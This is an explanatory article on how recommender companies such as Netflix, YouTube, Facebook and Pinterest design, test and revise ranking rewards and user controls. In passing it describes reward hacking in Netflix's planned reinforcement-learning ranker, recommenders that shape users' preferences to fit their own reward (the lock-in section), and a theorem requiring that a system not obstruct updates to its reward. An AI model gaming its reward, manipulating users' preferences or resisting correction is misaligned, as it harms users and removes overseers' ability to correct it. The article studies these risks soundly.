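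training loss = Σ weight × ranking error

If an evening with a new series has a weight of 3 and a ten-minute play has a weight of 0.5, the same error counts six times as much on the series, so the ranker learns to prioritize getting the more valuable cases right. Netflix uses the weights to reflect satisfaction, but also to balance films, games, live events and podcasts for business reasons.

*GenPage* (Wang, Pan et al., 2026) describes a model that composes the whole home page. Its reward system scores every title the user saw. A series watched in one night scores higher than ten minutes of a film, and an abandoned title scores below zero. Netflix tunes this system through A/B tests to keep it in line with long-term satisfaction. In training, the sign of the score marks the title as a good or bad choice, and its size sets how much weight the example gets.

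The team is also working on a reinforcement learning version, which needs a reward for pages that nobody has seen, so another model predicts it. This creates a risk of reward hacking, in which the system finds pages whose reward the model overestimates. The predictions are most reliable for pages like those Netflix already shows, so the training penalises pages that differ too much from them. Predicted rewards rose in offline tests, but Wang and colleagues call this evaluation "largely circular" because the model that scored the pages also supplied the rewards for training. Netflix hasn't yet tested this version on members.

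The simpler version of GenPage raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24% in a 14-day test. GenRec raised the company's core online measure by 0.006% in a four-week test on about 10% of traffic. Both tests replaced the whole ranking model, so they can't show how much the learned weights contributed.

GenPage also changed the mix of titles that members saw, including the balance between new and established titles and between series and films, although nobody had intended this. Wang and colleagues suspect that parts of the old system, such as the reward system, don't yet fit the new model. A reward that Netflix tuned for one ranker may therefore need retuning for the next, even if members haven't changed.

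GenRec gives a rare measurement of how fast a learned component ages. Netflix updates the underlying language model infrequently and trains it further for ranking much more often. The further training improved ranking by 35 to 50% when the underlying model was new, and by about 80% two weeks later. Li and colleagues attribute the growing gap partly to the underlying model falling behind on what is popular and what members want. These figures don't measure how fast the reward models age, but they show a visible difference after two weeks in a model trained on the same members.

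### When the proxy comes from another stage of life

A proxy learned from past data can be wrong for Ana even if it is accurate for the people in that data. Suppose her service wants to promote series that people keep watching for sixty days. It finds that parents of newborns watch on about eight times as many days over the full sixty days as in the first week, because they need help night after night. It then uses that ratio to predict everyone's sixty-day viewing from their first week.

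Ana's sister comes to stay and brings a baby. Ana watches an infant-care series on three evenings that week and once more later. She also starts a gardening series, which she watches every Saturday.

| | Days watched in the first week | Forecast for 60 days | Actual days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant-care series | 3 | 24 | 4 |
| Gardening series | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The service ranks the infant-care series far above the gardening series, although Ana ends up watching the gardening series more than twice as often. More data from parents of newborns would make the ratio more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking.

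A filter like Spotify's would lower the forecast if weeks passed without viewers like Ana coming back. But the next infant-care series would start from the same prior, so its forecast would also be too high at first. Spotify's method allows a different prior for each category of podcast, but that would help only partly here. With a ratio of 9 for gardening and 8 for infant care, the forecasts are 9 and 24, and the order is still wrong. The service has to learn separate ratios for people at different stages of life, or at least for people who have recently changed what they search for.

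### Asking users whether it was worthwhile

Forecasts of viewing can't show whether Ana was glad she watched, so some services ask users directly, for example with a questionnaire after a video. Only a tiny share of views get an answer. A service can train a model on those answers to predict what everyone else would have said, then add the prediction to the score with its own weight. Or it can use the answers directly as labels when training the ranker. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* compares its own method with earlier systems of both kinds, including one designed to handle sparse answers and bias in who responds.

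That bias can be large. Suppose a service surveys 10,000 parents of newborns and 10,000 parents whose children have started school, all of whom have just watched an infant-care video to the end. Of the parents of newborns, 4% answer, and 70% of those who answer call the video worthwhile. Of the parents of schoolchildren, 1% answer, and 20% of those who answer call it worthwhile.

| | Answers | Said "worthwhile" |
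|---|---|---|
| Parents of newborns | 400 | 280 |
| Parents of schoolchildren | 100 | 20 |
| Together | 500 | 300 |

A model whose only input is behaviour estimates a 60% chance that someone who finishes an infant-care video is satisfied. If the service gives each answer from the second group four times the weight, to correct for that group's lower response rate, the estimate drops to 45%. That is a better average for all 20,000 parents, but it's still more than twice the right figure for people like Ana, so the model also needs an input that indicates which group she belongs to.

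Reweighting also can't correct for differences within a group. The one parent in a hundred who answers may like the service more than the other 99 do, and people who have left don't get the questionnaire.

A model trained on answers becomes outdated because it learns what behaviour meant when the answers were given. That meaning can change when Ana's life changes or when the service does. If the service introduces autoplay, reaching the end of a video becomes weaker evidence of satisfaction for everybody, but a model trained on the old answers still counts it as strong evidence. Retraining on new clicks won't correct this, because the clicks come without answers.

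The service therefore has to keep surveying a small random sample of users and compare their answers with the model's predictions, separately for each group. With 100 answers from a group, chance typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points, so if the model predicts 60% satisfaction and only 40% of the group say they were satisfied, the model is out of date for that group. At a response rate of 1%, getting 100 answers takes 10,000 questionnaires per group. Each service has to learn from its own results how often to repeat the check, because a one-week live test, like the one on the short-video platform, is too short to show a model going out of date.

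### New weights for every request

Pinterest adjusts the weights without changing the predictions. Its agent sets two weights, one for saves and one for views of related pins, which users see when they look further into a pin. Each weight has seven possible values, so the agent chooses from 49 pairs.

To learn what the pairs do, Pinterest gives a random pair to 1.25% of requests and records what happens. A model then uses the person's profile, recent actions and device to predict two probabilities for each pair, that the request leads to at least one save and that it leads to at least one related view. The agent picks the pair with the highest value of

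α × chance of a related view + (1 − α) × chance of a save

People set α, the weight the company gives one outcome relative to the other, and can change it at any time without retraining the model.

Suppose one pair of weights gives Ana a 10% chance of a save and a 30% chance of a related view, and another gives 14% and 25%. With α at 0.24, the values are 0.148 and 0.166, so the agent chooses the second pair. With α at 0.5, the values are 0.200 and 0.195, so the agent chooses the first.

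Before going live, Zhou and colleagues trained the model on 14 days of the random requests and checked it on the following seven. For each setting of α, they kept only the requests where the random pair matched the agent's choice, roughly one in 49, and averaged the results. Because the pairs were random, these results are a fair sample of what the agent would achieve. They tried 25 settings this way and took three to a two-week live test, each on 1% of traffic.

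With α at 0.24, saves rose by 0.66%, related views by 0.30% and "successful sessions" (those with at least one key positive action) by 0.13%. To test whether the agent had merely found better average weights, the team gave a group of users fixed weights equal to the agent's averages, raising the weight for related views from 9.1 to 11.83.

| | Saves | Related views | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
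| Fixed weights at the agent's averages | −0.24% | +0.07% | +0.02% |
| Weights chosen for each request | +0.12% | +0.21% | +0.11% |

The benefit thus came from choosing different weights for different requests. It's small, but the comparison is unusually clear.

The offline check ranked the three settings almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.986 and above, though three points are few for a correlation. It was worse at predicting whether a change would help at all. In a second test, which gave each group of users its own α, the check predicted that the balanced setting would raise saves by 3.12% among users who were neither frequent savers nor regular visitors, but their saves fell by 1.42%. That group may well include people whose recommendations no longer fit, so a company shouldn't rely on the offline check for that group.

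The agent can respond to Ana quickly because it uses her recent actions. But it chooses weights only to increase saves and related views, so a baby blanket she saves for her sister counts as much as a planting plan for her own garden. It also doesn't account for retention, because it doesn't plan beyond the current request.

### When the service causes the change that it learns from

All three systems learn from user behavior that they also influence. A reward that adjusts to that behavior therefore also adjusts to changes the service caused, and can count those changes as evidence of what people want.

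Suppose Ana's service showed each person like her 50 nostalgic compilations last year, and each watched 10. This year it showed each of them 100, and each watched 30. A reward based on total viewing would give compilations three times as much credit. Much of the increase comes from showing more of them, so the service should look at the share of shown compilations that people watch, which rose from 20% to 30%.

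The service may have caused even this smaller rise, if repeated exposure made people fonder of compilations. To find out, it needs a random group of similar users who kept getting 50. If they now watch 22%, only 2 of the 10 percentage points come from outside causes and the other 8 from the extra showings. If the reward includes all 10 points, it creates an influence incentive, because showing more compilations raises the value of showing them. The problem then gets worse with each automatic update, even though nobody has changed the formula.

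*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) illustrates why it matters to adjust for how much content people were shown. After that adjustment, browsing a lot of content without looking closely was often a misleading sign of later retention in the paper's data. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content were more reliable signs. The analysis can't establish whether the service had created the habits it measured.

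Creating habits is part of the goal at Spotify, where Maystre and colleagues assume that recommendations serve people in the long run by helping them form "item-level listening habits", such as returning to a podcast whenever a new episode comes out. That's probably true for many listeners. But if Ana still plays an infant-care podcast every morning out of habit, she adds sixty active days to its record, which makes the podcast look more valuable for the next parent.

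### Safeguards and how far companies have tested them

No safeguard separates the two kinds of change completely. Companies already use several that reduce the risk, although mostly for other reasons.

| Safeguard | Already in use or tested | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes gathered outside the feed | Spotify learns stickiness from podcasts that people discover anywhere in the app, including by searching; some video services train on questionnaires | Whether this stops the reward from following changes that the service caused |
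| Limits on movement | Pinterest allows only 49 pairs of weights, and returns to fixed weights if the agent fails; Netflix penalises large departures in offline training | How much worse the results would be without the limits |
| A comparison group on the old system | Spotify ran one for two months, and Netflix and Pinterest for two to four weeks | Whether a group kept for years would reveal slow changes in users |
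| A separate reward model used only for checking | Wang and colleagues suggest it | Everything |

An outcome from outside the feed is useful because recommendations don't directly determine it. If compilations gain credit in the reward but a random sample of users say they are no more worthwhile than last year, the service should stop the increase. Recommendations can still affect such an outcome indirectly, though. Someone who has seen a hundred compilations may start searching for them and sincerely call them worthwhile.

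Limiting how fast a weight can change prevents sudden jumps, but a weight that rises by 10% a month can still triple within a year. The service therefore also needs fixed outer bounds, like the range of values that Pinterest gives its agent. The monthly limit also slows down changes that users need. In Ana's earlier example, raising the weight on a like from 5 to 20 put the tomato video first. At 10% a month, that change would take 15 months.

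The penalty in Netflix's offline training has a similar cost. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

penalty ∝ Σ p_new × log(p_new / p_old)

If the old policy gives Ana a gardening row 1% of the time, raising that to 2% adds a very small penalty. Raising it from 1% to 50% adds a penalty about 400 times as large. The penalty keeps the system away from strange pages that the reward model might overrate, but it applies equally to a page that is new only because Ana has changed. A service could reduce the penalty for people whose own searches show a lasting change.

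A comparison group is the best way to detect changes caused by a new reward, because life events happen equally often in both groups. If interest in compilations rises only among users on the adjusting reward, the reward is the likely cause. A service with ten million users could keep 1% of them on the old reward. If 2% of users have a major life change each month, about 2,000 people in the comparison group will be in a position like Ana's that month, which is enough for a useful comparison.

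The comparison group has to stay separate to be informative. If one model trains on everybody's behaviour, changes in the main group will also affect the comparison group's recommendations. People in the comparison group may also get worse recommendations for as long as they stay in it. Moving them out after a few months would be fairer to them, but the company could then no longer measure the slow changes it most needs to measure. Even a perfect comparison doesn't show which of the two outcomes users would prefer, since the old reward influenced people too.

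### What retention leaves out

Most of these systems treat continued use as the closest measure of satisfaction they have. Although it's still a proxy, it's a better target than clicks, and for a subscription company it's close to the business goal.

Retention takes a long time to measure, so companies often use a faster signal instead. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a reward based on how soon a user returns to the app. Because that number is available only after each session ends, the system also uses immediate feedback as a guide, since the two are positively correlated. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization* similarly finds that the median time to the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions longer than five minutes than after briefer ones. But the data are observational, and people who use an app a lot may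 have both longer sessions and shorter gaps. Lengthening Ana's sessions wouldn't necessarily bring her back sooner, and if it did, she might be returning out of habit.

People also stay for reasons unrelated to the recommendations. Ana might keep her subscription because her child watches cartoons, or because she has forgotten to cancel. Either way, her staying would count as a success for whatever the service had been showing her.

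Some rewards for long-term use could discourage change. Maystre and colleagues mention a 2022 study at a video service that trained a system on five stand-ins for long-term use, including repeated consumption and persistent topics. Someone whose interest has just moved from babies to gardening has no persistent topic yet, so a system rewarded for persistence could earn more reward by continuing to show her videos about babies.

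Suppose two home pages are each tested on 1,000 people in Ana's position. With the first, 900 are still subscribers after two months, and 300 of the original 1,000 say that most of what they watched was worthwhile. With the second, 880 remain and 700 say so. The first page scores higher under a reward based on retention. The company may also prefer it, since the 20 extra subscribers bring in money, but it would be wrong to say the choice was made for the users' satisfaction.

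Retention also counts some good results as failures. A parent might join for help with a baby's sleep, get it, and cancel once the baby sleeps through the night. To tell this parent apart from someone who left because the videos were useless, the service would have to ask people who cancel whether they found what they came for, and include their answers when it next estimates what each behaviour is worth.

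## Revising the reward on a schedule or after a trigger

In re-specification, people deliberately change what the reward measures or how much each part counts, whereas retraining only fits the model to newer data. For example, an automatic update won't add a question asking people who cancel whether they found what they came for. Someone has to notice that the answer is missing, decide that it matters and add it to the reward.

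If Ana's service rewards minutes watched and retrains every night, it may get better at predicting how long she watches, but it still ranks by minutes. A reward whose weights adjust automatically falls between retraining the model and revising the reward. Frequent retraining can make a system look well maintained, so an auditor should ask separately when anyone last revised the reward, and why.

### YouTube, from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

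According to YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company began building its recommender in 2008, when the homepage showed everybody the most popular videos. By early 2011 its engineers were using machine learning to maximise clicks. *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Business Insider's interview with engineering director Cristos Goodrow, reports that view counts surged as a result, but people hopped from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and the system would still count the click as a success.

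YouTube's machine learning had been maximising clicks for about a year when, on 15 March 2012, the company made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%, while the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. YouTube told creators in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that the system now counted the time people would spend on the suggested video and on the ones after it. Some creators had started making shorter videos to raise the share that people finished, and others longer ones to collect more minutes, but YouTube advised against both.

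YouTube used the watch-time reward for about four years. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that critics inside and outside the company blamed it for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. A spokeswoman told them that YouTube had changed the algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts the ratings of everyone who wasn't asked, and YouTube checks its predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

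This revision had problems too. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that the audience of an extremist channel won't give it low ratings. On one such channel, the latest videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. YouTube accepts that people can be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and uses human evaluators to identify content it should demote regardless of ratings.

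Clicks and watch time also stayed in the system. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. YouTube declined to tell Bergen and Shaw how it uses its metrics to rank videos, so outsiders can't judge how much the 2016 revision changed.

### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006 and for years ranked posts by how likely people were to like, comment on or otherwise react to them. Among other changes to the formula, it began using reading time to detect clickbait in 2014, according to the Associated Press' *A look at Facebook's changes over the years in what you see* (2018).

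The larger revision followed a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Metz, reporting for CNN Business from internal documents, writes that Facebook drew up its plan that December and launched it in early 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people.

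Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe Facebook's new points system, in which a like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score for the relationship between the people involved. Before multipliers, a photo of someone's tomatoes with 100 likes would score 100, while a post with 10 likes and 10 furious comments would score 310.

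The company's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the algorithm.

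In spring 2020, almost two years after those surveys, Facebook reduced the weight on predicted comments and reshares further down the sharing chain, but only for posts about civic matters and health. According to a staff memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the metric in dispute.

The publishers and parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm, and their accounts don't show how much it changed public debate. Facebook denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, and pointed out that some had been growing for decades. The surveys are better evidence that the revision failed some users. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined" in 2017, so Facebook had replaced its reward without knowing whether the old one was at fault.

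### Why a fixed reward eventually does harm

YouTube's click reward and Facebook's points both improved the metrics they targeted while something those metrics didn't measure got worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, this happens with every reward that leaves something out.

In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the reward covers only J of them, and J is smaller than L. Value rises with every attribute. Limited resources, such as users' attention, prevent all of them from rising together. One of the paper's examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality. With a made-up starting point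 and a minimum of zero for each attribute, the system might move through these states:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises all the way, but total value peaks midway and ends below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn with an attribute's sensitivity, meaning the value that a small increase adds per unit of resources used:

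sensitivity = (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s)

Here U is total value, C the use of resources and s the level of the attribute. In the example, the sensitivity equals 1/(2s). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so trading some diversity for revenue raises total value. Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1. After that, every such trade lowers total value, but the system keeps making them because its reward doesn't include what it gives up.

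The general theorem requires that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising an incomplete reward for long enough brings value down to or below any given level. In the table, the minimum of zero limits the loss.

Repeated updates can prevent the decline. At each update, people choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivity and reward those. Close to the current state, any rise in the new reward then also raises total value. In the "Later" row, people would switch the reward to diversity and well-being, and the system would move back towards the middle. The guarantee has several requirements:

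- The system must be efficient, so that it gives up diversity only as far as it needs to for more revenue or quality. If it might destroy a lot of diversity for almost no revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.
- People must know which attributes are most sensitive at the moment.
- They must update the reward before the system has moved far. Halving the system's speed lets them wait twice as long.
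- The system must not obstruct the updates.

The speed requirement may help explain why YouTube's click reward lasted only about a year once machine learning was maximising it. It also means a company can optimise less aggressively instead of revising more often. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works on limiting optimisation.

What people value never changes in this model, so it gives a reason to revise the reward even for users whose lives stay the same. Changes in the lives of users like Ana are another reason. Suppose diversity becomes twice as valuable to her when the service is at the midway point. Its sensitivity rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and a reward that leaves out diversity is now wrong for her, although nothing on the service has changed.

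### A simple model of the interval

Revisions also cost something, in staff time and in worse recommendations during tests. Suppose a revision costs c and brings the weekly loss from an outdated reward down to zero, after which that loss grows by d each week. If the company revises every T weeks, its average weekly cost is

c/T + dT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest when c/T² = d/2, which gives

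T = √(2c/d)

With c = 200 and d = 4, measured in thousands of worthwhile views, the best interval is √100 = 10 weeks. The average loss is then 20 + 20 = 40 thousand views a week. Revising every 5 weeks or every 20 would raise the loss to 50 thousand, so a rough estimate of c and d is good enough. Revising once a year would raise it to about 108 thousand.

If each revision rests on surveys and tests that are eight weeks old on average, the reward is already eight weeks out of date when it goes live. This adds a loss of 4 × 8 = 32 a week however often the company revises the reward, so the company would gain more from faster testing than from more frequent revisions. The model also assumes that every revision succeeds, but Facebook's didn't.

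Life events fit the model badly. Ana's loss was close to zero for years and then jumped when her child started school, rather than growing a little each week. Suppose the mismatch makes her miss six worthwhile videos a week until the service detects it, and each check, such as a short questionnaire, annoys her as much as missing one. Checking every 10 weeks for five years means 26 checks and, after the jump, an average wait of five weeks, for a total loss equivalent to 26 + 30 = 56 videos. A trigger that prompts a check after three weeks of changed searches would lead to five checks over the same period, including four false alarms, for a total of 18 + 5 = 23.

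Revising the reward can also be worthwhile when the company's averages show no need for it. Suppose 2% of users are always in the first month after a major change, and each one's mismatch lasts a month. The total loss is then the same every week, so d is zero and, under the formula, the company would never revise the reward. But a better reward might halve the loss for those 2%.

### From a trigger to a candidate reward

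A company therefore needs both triggers and a schedule. A trigger should also specify whose recommendations to review, because one person's new hobby doesn't justify changing the reward for everyone.

| Trigger | Example | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| One person's behaviour changes and stays changed | Ana searches for gardening videos for three weeks | Her user estimate, and whether the weights for new parents still suit her |
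| Survey answers in a group depart from the predictions | The model predicts that 60% of parents of schoolchildren are satisfied, and 40% say they are | The reward for that group |
| The service changes | Autoplay makes finishing a video weaker evidence of value | The weights for everybody |
| Creators adapt to the reward | Titles warn of symptoms that the videos never discuss | What the reward measures |
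| Nothing has happened for six months | | Everything, since triggers detect only what someone thought to monitor |

Monitoring many groups produces false alarms. If a company checks 20 groups every week and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about one a week. If it acts only when a group fails two independent checks in a row, it will get about one every 20 weeks, but it will take a week longer to respond to real changes.

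After an alarm, the company should run the perfect-prediction test before it changes the reward. Facebook's fall in engagement was a good reason to investigate, but it didn't show what was wrong.

If the reward is the problem, the company needs new evidence of what users value. Likes and voluntary ratings come disproportionately from enthusiasts, so the company should survey a random sample of users, plus extra people from the affected group and some who have stopped using the service. It should also set aside some of the answers, as YouTube does, and use them only to test the new reward.

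Each candidate reward should differ from the current one as little as possible. Facebook's revision gave more prominence to posts from close friends, which users found more meaningful, but it also rewarded comments and reshares, which encouraged outrage. Testing these changes separately might have let the company keep one without the other. Before any test, the team should write down what it expects to improve, what might get worse and which result would make it abandon the candidate.

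### Testing the candidate

A replay on logs is an easy first test. The company re-sorts last month's lists of candidate videos with the new reward and checks which videos change position. If alarming videos about children's health rise to the top, the team can drop the new reward before any user sees the result. The replay has the usual limits of tests on past data, so the company should give most weight to requests for which it chose videos at random.

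The live test should run longer than the slowest group's adaptation lag, with enough time afterwards for people to judge what they watched. Its main measure should be users' own assessments or another outcome that the old reward didn't target. A test judged on views would have rejected YouTube's move to watch time on the first day. Facebook made the mistake of letting a proposed repair depend on the metric that needed repairing.

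Even a long test on randomly chosen users can miss how creators will respond to a new reward. A political party won't rewrite its posts because 1% of its audience has a new feed. To see that response, a company could launch the new reward in a few countries first and compare them with similar countries on the old one. Creators who sell worldwide may not react until the launch is complete, so the company should keep monitoring afterward and be ready to restore the old reward.

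Users whose lives recently changed need a separate check, which requires a large test. Suppose each version has 100,000 users, 2% of them have had a major change, and 5% of those answer a survey. That gives 100 answers per version, enough to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 answers per version, which would require 800,000 users in each. Inviting more of the changed users to take the survey is usually easier than enlarging the test.

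Finally, the company should record who approved the revision, what evidence they relied on, what they expected the change to do, and who disagreed. The record should also give a date for the next review. Without this record, a later engineer can see that a comment counts 30 times as much as a like, but can't tell whether the reason for that weight still holds.

### When fresh evidence repeats the old preference

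Ana could still get baby videos even if this procedure worked perfectly. Carroll and colleagues argue that periodic retraining may not undo reward lock-in, because once a system has held someone to her old preferences, she may sincerely ask for the same things again.

Suppose the service shows Ana nostalgic compilations every summer, and they keep her interested in infant care. Each autumn it asks what she values, and she gives infant care the highest score. The company builds a new reward from her answer that is the same as the old one. None of the survey triggers goes off, because her answers match the predictions.

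More frequent revision doesn't necessarily help. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that replans at every step from the person's current preferences, which is like revising the reward continually. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, this system leaves Bob alone while he holds his original views. If he has been converted, it keeps showing him conspiracy videos because he now values them, even though doing nothing would return him to his original views.

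One reply is to judge each recommendation by the preferences Bob would have had without the system. This works if the comparison starts from a fixed date before his conversion, but if the comparison restarts at every step, this fails too. Bob has already been converted, so the system judges today's video by his converted preferences and shows it. It plans to stop tomorrow, when he would have recovered if left alone. But the video keeps him converted, so the next day the system makes the same plan.

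A real company can't observe what Bob would have wanted if he had never been converted, but it can ask other people. Carroll and colleagues suggest using a large and varied population to learn what people value in each condition, assuming that different people can be in the same condition and change in similar ways. For Ana, the service would need to have withheld the compilations from a random group of parents. Suppose that after their children start school, 30% of this group still prefer infant care, compared with 80% of the parents who saw the compilations. Then, out of every 100 parents who saw them, at least 50 of the 80 who prefer infant care would have wanted something else without the compilations.

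The service could also give a random sample of users a break from the compilations, as in the earlier test for strengthened interest, and then ask again. But if the influence is permanent, the service will learn nothing from the break and will have withheld videos that people sincerely wanted.

Events outside the service may also interrupt the lock-in. Ana might spend a week in a friend's garden and come home wanting to grow tomatoes. If the service takes four weeks to revive her old interest, a survey every 10 weeks has a 40% chance of reaching her before then, and a trigger based on her searches has a better chance. Frequent revision therefore helps if people sometimes escape the lock-in without the service's help.

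The argument about lock-in rests on constructed examples, and Carroll and colleagues claim only that retraining may be insufficient. If the comparison of parents showed a large effect, the company would have good reason to remove the compilations from the reward and offer everyone in the group some gardening videos, but it still wouldn't know whether Ana was one of the five in eight.

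## Letting users say that they have changed

Comparing groups of parents can't show what Ana herself wants, but she can tell the service. If she is still interested in the compilations, she may have nothing to report. Once her interests have changed, she can say so in one sentence, long before her clicks would show it.

### What a statement adds to behaviour

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the reader's feed may keep recommending articles about the illness. Two weeks of clicks don't show that the interest depended on the tests, but the reader could have said so immediately.

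A user's statement can also be much stronger evidence of change than a click. Suppose 2% of parents like Ana have lost interest in infant care in the past month, and these parents skip 80% of infant-care videos while the others skip 50%. A single skip then raises the probability that Ana has changed from 2% to 3.2%. Now suppose 10% of the parents who have changed tell the service that they no longer want these videos, compared with 0.1% of the others. If Ana says this, the probability rises from 2% to 67%. About ten skips in a row would be equally strong evidence.

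If Ana doesn't complain, however, the probability that she has changed only falls from 2% to 1.8%, because 90% of the parents who have changed say nothing.

Ana's statement is both an instruction and evidence about what she will click. Even after she makes it, there is a one in three chance that she would still click like a parent who hasn't changed, so a service that treated it only as evidence might keep showing her some baby videos. Similarly, an owner who tells the smart pantry to stop ordering Doritos isn't predicting that any Doritos in the house would go uneaten. When Ana speaks, the service should update its user estimate and also store her request as a rule.

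### Three instructions in the score

Trattner points out that reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. They also affect the score differently. In the first scoring example, the infant-sleep video had 6.9 points and the tomato-pruning video had 5.6.

**"Show less"** works as a weight. The service subtracts a penalty d from every infant-care video:

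new score = old score − d × m

Here m is 1 if the video is about infant care and 0 if it isn't. With d = 2, the infant-sleep video drops to 4.9 and the tomato video ranks first. An infant-care video that had 9 points would drop to 7 and still rank above the tomato video, which is reasonable if Ana asked for fewer baby videos rather than none. For example, pressing Facebook's "Not interested" button, originally called "Show less", temporarily lowers the ranking score, according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), which doesn't give a duration.

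**"Pause for a month"** is a timed rule:

show the video only if m = 0 or the end date has passed

Until that date, the video's score doesn't matter. Meta's *User Control* lists a Facebook setting that works this way, a 30-day "snooze", but it applies to all suggested posts, so Ana would also stop seeing suggested posts about gardening.

The service also needs a plan for when the pause ends. It will have collected no new evidence about Ana's interest in infant care, so unless it has corrected its estimate in some other way, her page will fill up with infant-care videos again. It would be better to resume with a few trial videos.

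**"Exclude until I say otherwise"** is a hard constraint:

choose the page with the highest total score, subject to m = 0 for every video on it

The constraint keeps infant-care videos off Ana's page, however long the service expects her to watch them. The service should apply the constraint when it selects candidates. If 1,500 of her 2,000 candidates are about babies, a filter at the end leaves only 500 to choose from. The constraint also has to cover the sidebar, notifications and emails.

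Keyword filters are the closest that current platforms come to this. Ana might filter out "nursery" and lose every video about plant nurseries.

A constraint also depends on the classifier that decides what counts as infant care. Suppose 1,000 of the candidate videos are about infant care and the classifier misses 5% of them, leaving 50. If the service's estimate of the user hasn't changed, the ranking model will still give those 50 the highest scores, and they could fill a page of 20. The service therefore has to correct the estimate even when it has a constraint.

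### How one video can undo an instruction

Many systems have no separate rule for a user's instruction and treat it as one more signal. Suppose Ana's service keeps one interest score for each topic and shows her the topic with the higher score. Infant care has 8 points and gardening has 3. Pressing "not interested" subtracts 6 points from a topic's score, and watching a video on it to the end adds 2.

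Ana presses the button on a baby video. Her score for infant care drops to 2, below her 3 for gardening, so the system recommends gardening videos instead. A week later her sister sends her a video about teething, and she watches all of it. Her infant care score rises to 4, so the baby videos come back, and each one she finishes adds another 2 points.

The score of 4 doesn't show that Ana objected, so she would get the same page as a parent whose interest had gradually fallen to 4. If the button subtracted 60 points instead of 6, it would take more baby videos to cancel her instruction, but the 28th would still cancel it.

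If the service stores a user's instruction to exclude baby videos separately from her interest score, the exclusion holds however much her viewing raises the score. She can still find baby videos by searching. If she has a second child and searches for newborn videos every day, the service can ask whether she wants to lift the exclusion.

Instagram's Explore page, where people find posts from accounts they don't follow, uses rejections at least partly as signals. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, the page's models predict how likely a user is to press "Not Interested" on a post and how likely she is to watch more than 95% of a video. The first prediction draws partly on how many posts she has rejected "in the recent past", so older rejections may stop counting. Meta also writes that the system "will attempt to filter out" content similar to what a user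 has rejected, but it doesn't promise to exclude it.

Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes how users of Threads, its text-based social network, can change their feed for three days by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that engaging with lots of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. A request for more gardening posts can therefore have an effect beyond the three days. But if Ana asks for fewer baby posts, she can't teach the algorithm in this way, because she can't react to posts that Threads doesn't show her, so they may return after three days. The request also has to be public, which makes it a poor tool for someone who has lost a pregnancy and told nobody.

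### What Instagram, Facebook and TikTok offer

Instagram offers a full reset of recommendations, which Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced as a test. It also has a list of topics called Your Algorithm, which came to short videos first and reached the main feed in June 2026, according to Search Engine Land. Facebook added its own topic list in October and began accepting instructions in the user's own words, which large language models interpret. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes both Facebook features.

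TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) describes the app's topic settings and filters. TikTok also lets people refresh their For You feed, the personalised feed that opens with the app. Dave's Computer Tips quotes the app's explanation of the refresh, and Search Engine Journal reports that existing filters remain in place afterwards.

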